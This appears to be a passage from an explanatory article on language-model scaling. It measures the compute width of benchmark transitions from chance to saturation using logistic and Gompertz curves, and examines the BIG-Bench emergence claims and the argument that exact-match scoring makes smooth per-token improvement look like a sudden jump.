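# How Much Training Compute Language Models Need to Go from Chance to Saturation on a Benchmark

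## How the width of a benchmark transition is measured

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Models trained with very little computation do no better than guessing on most benchmarks, while those trained with enough get nearly every question right. Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve between these two levels when plotted against the logarithm of training computation.

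Researchers have argued over the width of the transition from chance to saturation since 2022, when papers reported "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. If accuracy climbs from guessing to near-perfect within a factor of three in training compute, a developer may be unable to tell from one model what the next can do. If the climb takes a factor of ten thousand, the developer can see it well in advance in smaller models. Papers describe the climb in different units, such as a slope, a fitted exponent or a jump on a plot. The transition width can serve as a common unit. It is the number of factors of ten in training compute between the point where the score is 10% of the way from guessing to the best attainable score and the point where it is 90% of the way.

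### Training compute and the logarithmic axis

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardly anyone counts them one by one. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and it rests on simple bookkeeping. For each token that it reads, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). With N parameters that makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change every parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

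$$C \approx 6ND$$

Chinchilla, for example, is a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations component by component for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND estimate. Figures from different methods can differ by more. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, Gopher's developers gave 5.76 × 10²³, and the component-by-component count gives 6.3 × 10²³. The estimate also depends on which parameters are included. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan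 and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers), while the Chinchilla team counted them. This matters mainly for small models, where the tables make up a larger share of the parameters.

None of this matters much on a logarithmic axis, where the unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten in training compute. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, and the three figures for Gopher differ by at most 0.10 OOMs.

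Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls as a power law in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The compute axis is logarithmic because, under a power law, equal multiples of compute produce equal proportional reductions in loss. With their exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whether the step is from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP or from 10²² to 10²³. A linear axis would hide this pattern by crowding the smaller runs near zero. For example, a run at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the smallest compute budget in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, would sit one hundred-thousandth of the way from zero to Chinchilla.

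A model's score depends on how its training compute is used as well as how much is used. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad four-option exam, because it had fewer parameters and was trained on more text. A transition width is therefore most meaningful within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same data and method.

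### Floor, ceiling and normalised accuracy

Raw accuracy runs from a chance floor to a ceiling, and on some benchmarks this range is narrower than 0 to 100%. The chance floor is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% with four answer options. Models can stay near it over a wide range of compute. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports 50.8% accuracy at 10²⁰ FLOP, against 50% for guessing. The ceiling is the highest accuracy a model can reach, and it is below 100% when the answer key is wrong or ambiguous for some questions.

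Normalised accuracy puts the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

$$q = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

On MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, Chinchilla's score of 67.5% rescales to 0.57. The 10% and 90% marks that define the transition width fall at raw scores of 32.5% and 92.5%. If faulty questions lowered the ceiling to 95%, the upper mark would drop to 88%. An error in the floor or ceiling therefore changes the width before any curve is fitted.

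*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with the ceiling set at 1, and adds a version with a lower ceiling in an appendix. It sets the floor at the average score of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, rather than calculating it from the number of options. This is sensible because a model that cannot answer a question may still assign higher probability to some options than to others.

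The 10% mark is hard to locate in the data. On a two-option benchmark it lies at 55%, only 5 points above guessing. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* gives a standard error of 4.8 points for a single accuracy measurement on COPA, a two-option benchmark with 100 questions, so one measurement is hardly enough to distinguish a model at the 10% mark from one that guesses. It is therefore usually better to fit a curve through all the points and read the width off it than to look for the two marks in the data.

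### The logistic curve

The curve that researchers most often fit is the logistic. Write x for the base-10 logarithm of training compute and m for the midpoint, the value of x at which normalised accuracy is one half. Then

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where k sets the steepness per OOM. To find the width, solve for the two marks. Accuracy reaches 0.9 when $e^{-k(x-m)} = 1/9$, which happens at a distance of ln 9 / k above the midpoint. By symmetry it reaches 0.1 at the same distance below. So

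$$\text{width} = \frac{2\ln 9}{k} = \frac{4.39}{k}$$

Many papers don't report k, but a reader can often estimate the slope from a plot. The logistic is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope s is k/4 per OOM. Substituting k = 4s into the formula gives width = 1.10/s. If a benchmark gains 27 points of normalised accuracy per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, its transition is 1.10/0.27, or about 4 OOMs, wide. The slope has to be in normalised accuracy, since 27 normalised points are only about 20 raw points on a four-option benchmark whose answer key has no errors.

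The same slope helps estimate how much scatter to expect. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher is 7 raw points, or about 9 normalised points, which at this slope corresponds to a third of an OOM. Because two training methods can differ by that much at equal compute, data pooled from many developers will not show a transition much narrower than a third of an OOM, even where each developer's own models would.

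Papers write the logistic in several ways, and the conversions differ. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where σ is the logistic function, z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training FLOP, y₀ is the floor and L the height from floor to ceiling. Their β is the k above, and the width is 4.39/β. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the rising part as

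$$\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

which is the same curve with the logarithm hidden. Here k = B × ln 10, and the width comes to 1.91/B. Anyone who mistook B for k would overstate the width by a factor of 2.3.

### The Gompertz curve

The logistic is a convenient curve for describing accuracy, but nobody has derived it or its symmetry from how models learn. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, instead derive a different S-curve from the power law in loss.

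Their argument takes a few lines. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and no model can remove it. The rest, the reducible loss, falls with compute as $L = AC^{-\alpha}$, where A and α are constants. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a reducible loss of L corresponds to a probability of about $e^{-L}$ per token. Suppose an answer is T tokens long, and the model has to get every one of them right, each independently of the others. The chance of a right answer is then

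$$(e^{-L})^T = e^{-ATC^{-\alpha}}$$

For a given task T is fixed, so it can merge into A, which leaves

$$Q = \exp(-AC^{-\alpha})$$

As a function of log compute this is the Gompertz curve. It leaves the floor quickly and creeps up on the ceiling.

The width follows as before. Solving for compute gives $C = (A/(-\ln Q))^{1/\alpha}$. The constant A drops out when one value of C is divided by another, and the distance from 10% to 90% is

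$$\text{width} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log_{10}\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} = \frac{1.34}{\alpha}$$

In this model, the width depends only on the exponent $\alpha$. Changing A, which depends on the length of the answer, shifts the whole curve along the logarithmic compute axis without changing its steepness. An answer twice as long needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the compute for the same accuracy.

Because of the asymmetry, going from 90% to 99% takes a further 1.02/α OOMs, while going from 1% to 10% takes only 0.30/α. The table compares the two curves and includes a worked example in which both have a width of 4 OOMs.

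| Step in normalised accuracy | Logistic | Gompertz | Logistic, width 4 | Gompertz, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.40/k | 0.30/α | 2.2 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs |
| 10% to 50% | 2.20/k | 0.52/α | 2.0 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| 50% to 90% | 2.20/k | 0.82/α | 2.0 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40/k | 1.02/α | 2.2 OOMs | 3.0 OOMs |

A slope read off the steep part of a plot gives nearly the same width whether the curve is a Gompertz or a logistic. The width is 1.13 divided by the steepest slope for the Gompertz and 1.10 divided by the steepest slope for the logistic, although the Gompertz is steepest at 37% rather than 50%.

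Near the ceiling, the error rate, 1 − Q, is approximately $AC^{-\alpha}$, so halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues put this at roughly 90 times for the scaling that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Solving $2^{1/\alpha} = 90$ gives α of about 0.154, so if the derivation holds, a transition should be about 8.7 OOMs wide. Both numbers are calculated from the paper's factor of 90 and do not appear in the paper itself. The exponent agrees with the original measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss falls with the 0.34 power of parameters and the 0.28 power of training tokens, and when compute is divided optimally between the two, these combine to 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), also about 0.154.

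A width of 8.7 OOMs is a factor of about 500 million in compute. At that width, no task that fits the derivation could show emergence in the sense of a sudden jump, and going from 90% to 99% would take another 6.6 OOMs. However, the width is sensitive to α, its only input. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the same form of loss law to two newer collections of web text and finds exponents of 0.30 and 0.43 on one, and 0.36 and 0.46 on the other. The same calculation then gives α values of 0.18 and 0.20, and widths of 7.6 and 6.6 OOMs.

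The assumptions are more doubtful than the exponents. Tokens in an answer are not independent, since a model that gets the first step of a sum right is more likely to get the second right. The α in these estimates describes loss on web text, and loss on arithmetic problems or law questions may fall faster or slower. The derivation also doesn't cover benchmarks whose questions differ in difficulty, because an average of many Gompertz curves with different midpoints is wider than any one of them and is no longer a Gompertz curve.

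The shape, at least, has independent empirical support. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and looked for a simple formula that described accuracy on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed, they settled on the same equation, −log Q = A/C^α, and fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. They rejected a plain power law in accuracy because it bends downwards everywhere, whereas scores on some benchmarks bend upwards at low compute before they flatten.

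### Why some S-curve always appears, and when its shape matters

An S-shape alone is weak evidence about how a model learns. A score cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so if it never decreases as compute grows, it must eventually flatten. Fogelson and colleagues use this fact to show that large differences in compute stop mattering on any bounded score. The score must also flatten at the low end, because a logarithmic compute axis extends to the left without end. The result is an S, or a staircase of several. Slow accumulation and sudden insight both produce an S, but the widths differ.

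Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a similar justification for using the logistic in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, and assume that a score rises about linearly with capability except where the benchmark is too hard or too easy for the model. Smoothing the corners where the line flattens at each end gives an S-curve. In their framework, the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, so it depends on the test as much as on the models taking it.

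When the data cover most of the climb, the exact formula makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues compared the logistic with a much more flexible rising curve on six benchmarks, fitting both to the upper edge of the scores that models reach at each level of compute, not the average. On models released after those used for the fit, the two curves had almost the same error (4.93 × 10⁻³ against 4.92 × 10⁻³), and the logistic was slightly better at placing the right share of models below the line.

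But when the data cover only the lower half of the curve, the estimated width depends on which function is fitted. Suppose a developer's models range from 10% to 50% normalised accuracy over 2 OOMs of compute. If the curve is logistic, reaching 90% takes another 2 OOMs beyond the 50% point, and reaching 99% takes 4.2. If it is a Gompertz curve, those distances are 3.1 and 7.1 OOMs. The width from 10% to 90% is therefore 4 OOMs in the first case and 5.1 in the second, even though both curves pass exactly through the two ends of the data.

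Khatri and colleagues found a severe case of this. They studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for right answers, and measured compute in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. One 100,000 GPU-hour run levelled off near a pass rate of 0.65. A power law fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, while one fitted from 5,000 hours onwards gave 0.74. The logistic gave 0.645 both times. It worked well in this setting, but the result may not hold for pre-training, and the run had already begun to level off by 50,000 hours.

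A good fit to data from before the bend proves very little about the width. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a logistic with a straight line in log compute, again for reinforcement learning. Both explain more than 99% of the variation on average over the range used for fitting, although a straight line has no width. Extrapolations beyond that range held up to about twice the compute in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. That doubling is 0.3 OOMs, a small part of any of the widths above. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cautiously fits ceilings only for its 20-million-parameter models, the only ones whose runs had reached saturation. Doing the same for the larger models would have needed about ten times more compute per run.

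Too little data from the steep part of a curve also distorts the estimate of its position. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because most models still get low scores on them.

The same problem arises when the horizontal axis is time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete half the time, and fitted an exponential to its growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic to the same 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. They acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either curve. Later results count against that particular fit. METR's May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at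 16 hours or more, several times the longest horizon in their data.

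## BIG-Bench and the first lists of emergent abilities

The belief that language models acquire abilities suddenly rests largely on plots from two 2022 papers. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and scored several families of models on it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used those results and others to define an emergent ability and list examples. *Emergence* (2025) counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper.

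The models in these papers date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are out of date. The scores are still useful for examining how much a plot of three or a dozen models can show about the width of a transition.

### BIG-Bench and its two scores for scaling

The tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, common sense, physics, social bias, software and much else. In one, the model unscrambles the letters of a word. In another it looks for checkmate in one move. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, list the main families with results:

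| Family | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-G | Google | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G Sparse | Google | 51 million to 46 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 125 million to 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 44 million to 280 billion |
| PaLM | Google | 8, 62 and 540 billion |

Most tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. Nobody trained the models further on the tasks.

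Srivastava and colleagues gave each task two scores for how it scales. Linearity is meant to be high when performance improves reliably with size, and breakthroughness when a model learns the task only beyond some critical size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formulas. Sort the models by size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Both formulas start from the overall change in score:

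$$I(y) = \operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)$$

This is the distance between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best model is smaller than the worst. Linearity L and breakthroughness B divide it by a typical step between neighbouring models:

$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\text{RootMeanSquare}(\{y_{i+1} - y_i\}_i)} \qquad B = \frac{I(y)}{\text{RootMedianSquare}(\{y_{i+1} - y_i\}_i)}$$

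One big step inflates the mean of the squares and so lowers L. The median ignores it, so B stays high. Three invented tasks, each with six models, show the effect:

| Scores, smallest model first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.50 | 2.3 | 50 |
| 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 | 2.4 | 25 |

Among the real tasks, Srivastava and colleagues marked qa_wikidata (factual questions) and linguistic_mappings (forming plurals and past tenses, for instance) as high in linearity, and modified_arithmetic (short sums) as high in breakthroughness.

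Neither score can be converted into a transition width, because the formulas use compute only to order the models. The second task in the table would get a breakthroughness of 50 whether the last two models differed in compute by a factor of 2 or 1,000. Breakthroughness also depends heavily on noise. The third task has almost the same jump as the second, but its scores vary twice as much before the jump, and that alone halves its breakthroughness. If most of the models score exactly zero, the median step is zero and breakthroughness has no finite value.

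Accuracy improves much more smoothly when averaged over many tasks. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Average accuracy closely followed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (the exponential of the loss), and the curves of accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for models of different sizes.

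However, a smooth average is weak evidence that the individual tasks improve smoothly. Suppose every task jumps from chance to its ceiling at a single point, and these points are spread evenly over 5 OOMs of compute. The average then climbs in a nearly straight line with a transition width of 4 OOMs, even though each task has a width of zero.

### What counted as emergent

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, adapting the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They expect performance to stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance, and they compare this to a phase transition. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

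This definition doesn't specify how much training compute the climb from chance to saturation takes. A climb that takes 4 orders of magnitude satisfies the first part as long as the smallest models tested score at chance and the largest scores above it.

Their main evidence is eight plots covering five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LaMDA, a Google family of the same size range as BIG-G. Four of the plots show BIG-Bench tasks, namely arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The other four show separate benchmarks:

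- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods
- grounded conceptual mappings, where the model has to apply an idea such as a compass direction to a small world drawn in text
- the broad exam MMLU
- Word in Context, which tests the understanding of word meanings

Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They had no numerical rule for "near chance", so two of them labelled the tasks together and called a task emergent only when they were confident and agreed. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, of which 25 first rose above chance with the largest LaMDA or GPT-3 model and 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and the remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions. Jason Wei published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which adds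 abilities reported in other papers.

No kind of task clearly dominated. The highest shares of emergent tasks were in analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic had a relatively low share, which surprised the authors because some of the earliest examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks.

Which list a task ended up on depended partly on how hard it was for the available models. Simple arithmetic is on the smooth list, modified arithmetic on the emergent list and multistep arithmetic on the flat list. This would happen if the three tasks had similar curves with different midpoints, and the models tested fell in the middle of the first curve, near the bottom of the second and before the start of the third. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The format of the questions probably matters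 too. TruthfulQA is one of the eight headline examples, yet Wei and colleagues put the BIG-Bench task of the same name among those where scores beat chance and did not depend on scale.

The survey also covers techniques that help only large models. In LaMDA, for instance, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and began to help at about 10²³ FLOP, though other researchers soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. These results are differences between two curves, one with the technique and one without, so they have no chance floor or transition width in the sense used here.

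### Where each ability left chance

The table covers six of the tasks in the eight plots. For each task, it compares the first model that Wei and colleagues report as above chance with the next smaller model in the same family. The training compute figures are theirs, and the last column gives the difference in compute between the two models in OOMs.

| Task | Family | Last model at chance | First model clearly above | Gap (OOMs) |
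|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (BIG-Bench) | GPT-3 | 6.7B, 1.20 × 10²² FLOP | 13B, 2.31 × 10²² FLOP | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic (BIG-Bench) | LaMDA | 29B, 2.30 × 10²² FLOP | 69B, 1.20 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.72 |
| Persian questions (BIG-Bench) | PaLM | 8B, 3.74 × 10²² FLOP | 62B, 2.90 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.89 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62B, 2.90 × 10²³ FLOP | 540B, 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.94 |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3 | 13B, 2.31 × 10²² FLOP | 175B, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.13 |
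| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1B, 1.28 × 10²² FLOP | 280B, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.63 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1B, 8.47 × 10²¹ FLOP | 70B, 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.82 |

The compute at which performance on a task rises above chance depends on the model as well as the task. GPT-3 13B and LaMDA 29B used nearly the same amount of compute, but only GPT-3 13B was clearly above chance in arithmetic. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including the Persian questions, PaLM 62B beat chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, even though both had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, and they state that they aren't claiming an ability requires any particular scale.

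Accuracy on a benchmark can stay at chance across a range of model sizes and still improve with more compute, as it did on Word in Context. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on this task even at its largest size. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM 540B later beat chance with the ordinary one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, or roughly one order of magnitude more.

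### What the gaps hide

The gap in the last column gives the range of compute within which the score visibly rose above chance. It is not a transition width, because the climb may take up a small part of that range or continue far beyond it.

The gaps in training compute between neighbouring models are widest at the top of each family. GPT-3 models are 0.24 to 0.46 OOMs apart up to 13 billion parameters, but the step from there to the largest model is 1.13 OOMs. The last step is 1.63 OOMs for Gopher and 1.82 for Chinchilla. Developers had good reason to space models this way, since large models are expensive and a few small ones are enough to check a trend in loss. But with such a wide last step, even a gradual improvement will look most like a jump at the right-hand edge of the plot.

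Most of the jumps are also at that edge. Apart from the BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues name nine abilities that emerged with few-shot prompting, and seven of them appeared at the largest model in the family. In those seven cases, there was no larger model in the same family to test whether the score would continue to 90% of the way to the ceiling or stall halfway. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it could stall.

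TruthfulQA on Gopher can serve as a worked example. The 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above chance, and the smaller ones did not beat it. Take the gain as 20 points, and assume a chance floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. Normalised accuracy at the largest model is then 0.20/0.75 = 0.27. For a logistic curve, ln(q/(1 − q)) is a straight line in log compute with slope k, so two points fix the width:

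$$\text{width} = \frac{4.39\,\Delta x}{\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2} - \ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}}$$

Here Δx is the 1.63 OOMs between the two models, q₂ is 0.27, and q₁ is the normalised accuracy of the 7.1-billion-parameter model. The difficulty is q₁. "At chance" could mean 0.001 or 0.05, which on this test are scores of 25.1% and 28.8%, and on a plot the two look much alike. The widths they imply don't:

| Normalised accuracy at 7.1B | Raw score | Width if logistic | Width if Gompertz |
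|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.1% | 1.2 OOMs | 3.0 OOMs |
| 0.01 | 25.8% | 2.0 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs |
| 0.05 | 28.8% | 3.7 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs |

There is no lower limit on the width of the transition, since a vertical jump anywhere between the two models would also fit. The most dramatic-looking point in the plot is therefore compatible with a transition of almost no width and with one that takes a millionfold increase in compute.

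Another Gopher model, halfway between the two on the logarithmic axis, would have narrowed this down considerably. It would have about 46 billion parameters and be trained with 8 × 10²² FLOP. It should score about 34% or 35% if the curve is one of those in the bottom row of the table, but should still score at chance if the transition is half an OOM wide.

The plot is some evidence against the widest estimates. The Gompertz curve derived from the loss on web text is about 8.7 OOMs wide. If it passed through Gopher's top score, it would put the 7.1-billion-parameter model at about 32%. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error near 25% is about 1.9 points, so a lead of 7 points over chance should normally have been visible. TruthfulQA is unusual, though, because its makers chose questions to trip up GPT-3 models, which may hold down the scores of similar models at the low end.

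Wei and colleagues also found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among models whose accuracy was close to chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that improves smoothly on a finer measure should still count as emergent. The answer depends on how scoring rules work, which is easiest to see in arithmetic.

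### Filling in the gaps with checkpoints

Testing a model repeatedly during its training gives more data points for less compute. Xia and colleagues did this with six sizes of OPT, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). From the 74 tasks, they picked 12 that scaled linearly and 6 that showed breakthroughs.

Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually. At about that perplexity, the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models also began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Until then they had been assigning higher probability to both, so they were getting better at the language of the task but not at choosing the right answer. When Xia and colleagues plotted each breakthrough task over training, they saw accuracy rise smoothly, whereas a comparison of finished models had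 shown a jump. However, the single-task curves fluctuated a lot, and a smooth rise can still happen within a small part of training.

Checkpoints are an imperfect substitute for finished models. At equal training compute, smaller OPT models generally did better than larger ones, except for the 125-million-parameter model. A large model stopped early is therefore somewhat worse than its compute suggests, and the width measured along one training run may differ from the width measured across finished models. The evidence also comes from only one model family and from multiple-choice questions. Still, for these six tasks, it is hard to reconcile with the most extreme reading of the 2022 plots, in which performance jumps without passing through intermediate levels.

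### Predicting one model's results from the others

If emergent abilities are unpredictable, as Wei and colleagues claimed, the other BIG-Bench results should be little help in predicting a missing one. To test this, Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 results covering 51 models and 313 subtasks, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. They hid some of the results and trained several kinds of predictor to fill them in from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples.

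When they hid results at random, the best predictors, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees, had a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and explained 95% of the variance. A simple baseline that adds an average effect for the model to an average effect for the task explained 71%. Results on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent were only slightly harder to predict, with 94% of the variance explained, compared with 95% for the other tasks.

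This is weaker evidence against sudden jumps than it seems, because the training data included results very similar to the hidden ones. To predict a model's score with two solved examples, the predictor could often use the same model's scores with one and three. Two of the six model families in the data were both BIG-G, with different settings for choosing the next token. Modified arithmetic was one of the most predictable tasks despite its high breakthroughness, and Ye and colleagues think this was because similar results in the training data already showed the jump. When they hid all results for certain families on certain tasks, the variance explained fell to 86%.

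Predicting larger models from smaller ones is the test that matters for emergence, and there the method did much worse:

| Hidden results | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All results with three solved examples | 0.06 | 93% |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.13 | 70% |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.27 | 15% |

One likely reason for the difference between GPT-3 and PaLM is that the data included other models with about as much compute as the largest GPT-3, whereas PaLM 540B had over four times as much as any other model. An error of 0.27 is very large here, because a task whose transition spans 4 orders of magnitude of compute gains at most about that much per order of magnitude. The typical error was therefore about as large as the entire rise such a task could show between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B. Adding a tenth of the large model's own results to the training data raised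 the variance explained to 68%.

The emergent label was a poor guide to which tasks were hard to predict. Ye and colleagues found the curves of the five worst-predicted tasks surprising, but identified nothing that the five had in common and left the reasons to future work. A common error in the individual cases they examined was to overestimate performance, sometimes by predicting an emergent jump that did not occur. The poor results are partly an artefact of the measure, because when a task's scores hardly vary, even a small overestimate eliminates the variance explained. Larger models' scores were also harder to predict than smaller models' scores, even when the predictor had the same number of training examples.

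The predictor had parameter counts but no training compute figures, so its failure on PaLM is limited evidence of how wide the transition from chance to saturation is. Extrapolation can also fail on a wide transition if all the smaller models are on its flat lower end, where noise hides the slope.

By 2023, researchers evaluating new models commonly used one of two subsets of BIG-Bench, BIG-Bench Lite or the more difficult BIG-Bench Hard, instead of the full collection. Ye and colleagues found that 8 well-chosen subtasks could represent the full collection as well as the 24 in BIG-Bench Hard. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* treats BIG-Bench as a key early investigation. The breakthroughness score has stayed in use longer than the full benchmark, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* applies it to small models that differ only in their random seed.

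## Arithmetic and the choice of scoring rule

Arithmetic is a convenient test of whether sharp transitions are real, because every answer is right or wrong and an experimenter can lengthen the problems one digit at a time. It also gave some of the earliest examples of emergence. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time and got less than 10% right on every other arithmetic task. The 175-billion-parameter model did much better on short problems. Its few-shot scores, as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists them, were:

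| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

The two models are 1.13 OOMs apart in training compute, so the three-digit scores put an upper limit on the transition width. Subtraction went from below 10% to 94.2%, which makes its width at most about 1.0 OOMs. For addition, the limit is 1.4 OOMs if the curve is logistic and 1.5 if it is Gompertz. Neither paper gives these limits, which come from the same two-point calculation as the TruthfulQA example and depend on one pair of models from one family.

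These transitions are far narrower than the 8.7 orders of magnitude implied by the loss on web text. Fitting them with the Gompertz model requires an exponent α of at least 0.9 for addition and 1.4 for subtraction, compared with 0.154 for web text. Either GPT-3 really learned short addition and subtraction problems over a small range of compute, or the scoring rule made slow improvement look fast.

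### How exact match can make smooth progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued for the second explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their argument begins with exact match, a scoring rule that gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all T tokens right with probability

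$$Q = p^T$$

Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, which makes p rise smoothly. (The Gompertz derivation by Fogelson and colleagues extends this argument.) The score can still seem to leap. In the invented example below, p follows a logistic curve with a transition width of 4 OOMs:

| Compute relative to the midpoint of p | One token (p) | Five tokens (p⁵) | Ten tokens (p¹⁰) |
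|---|---|---|---|
| −1 OOM | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| +1 OOM | 75% | 24% | 5.6% |
| +2 OOMs | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| +3 OOMs | 96% | 83% | 70% |
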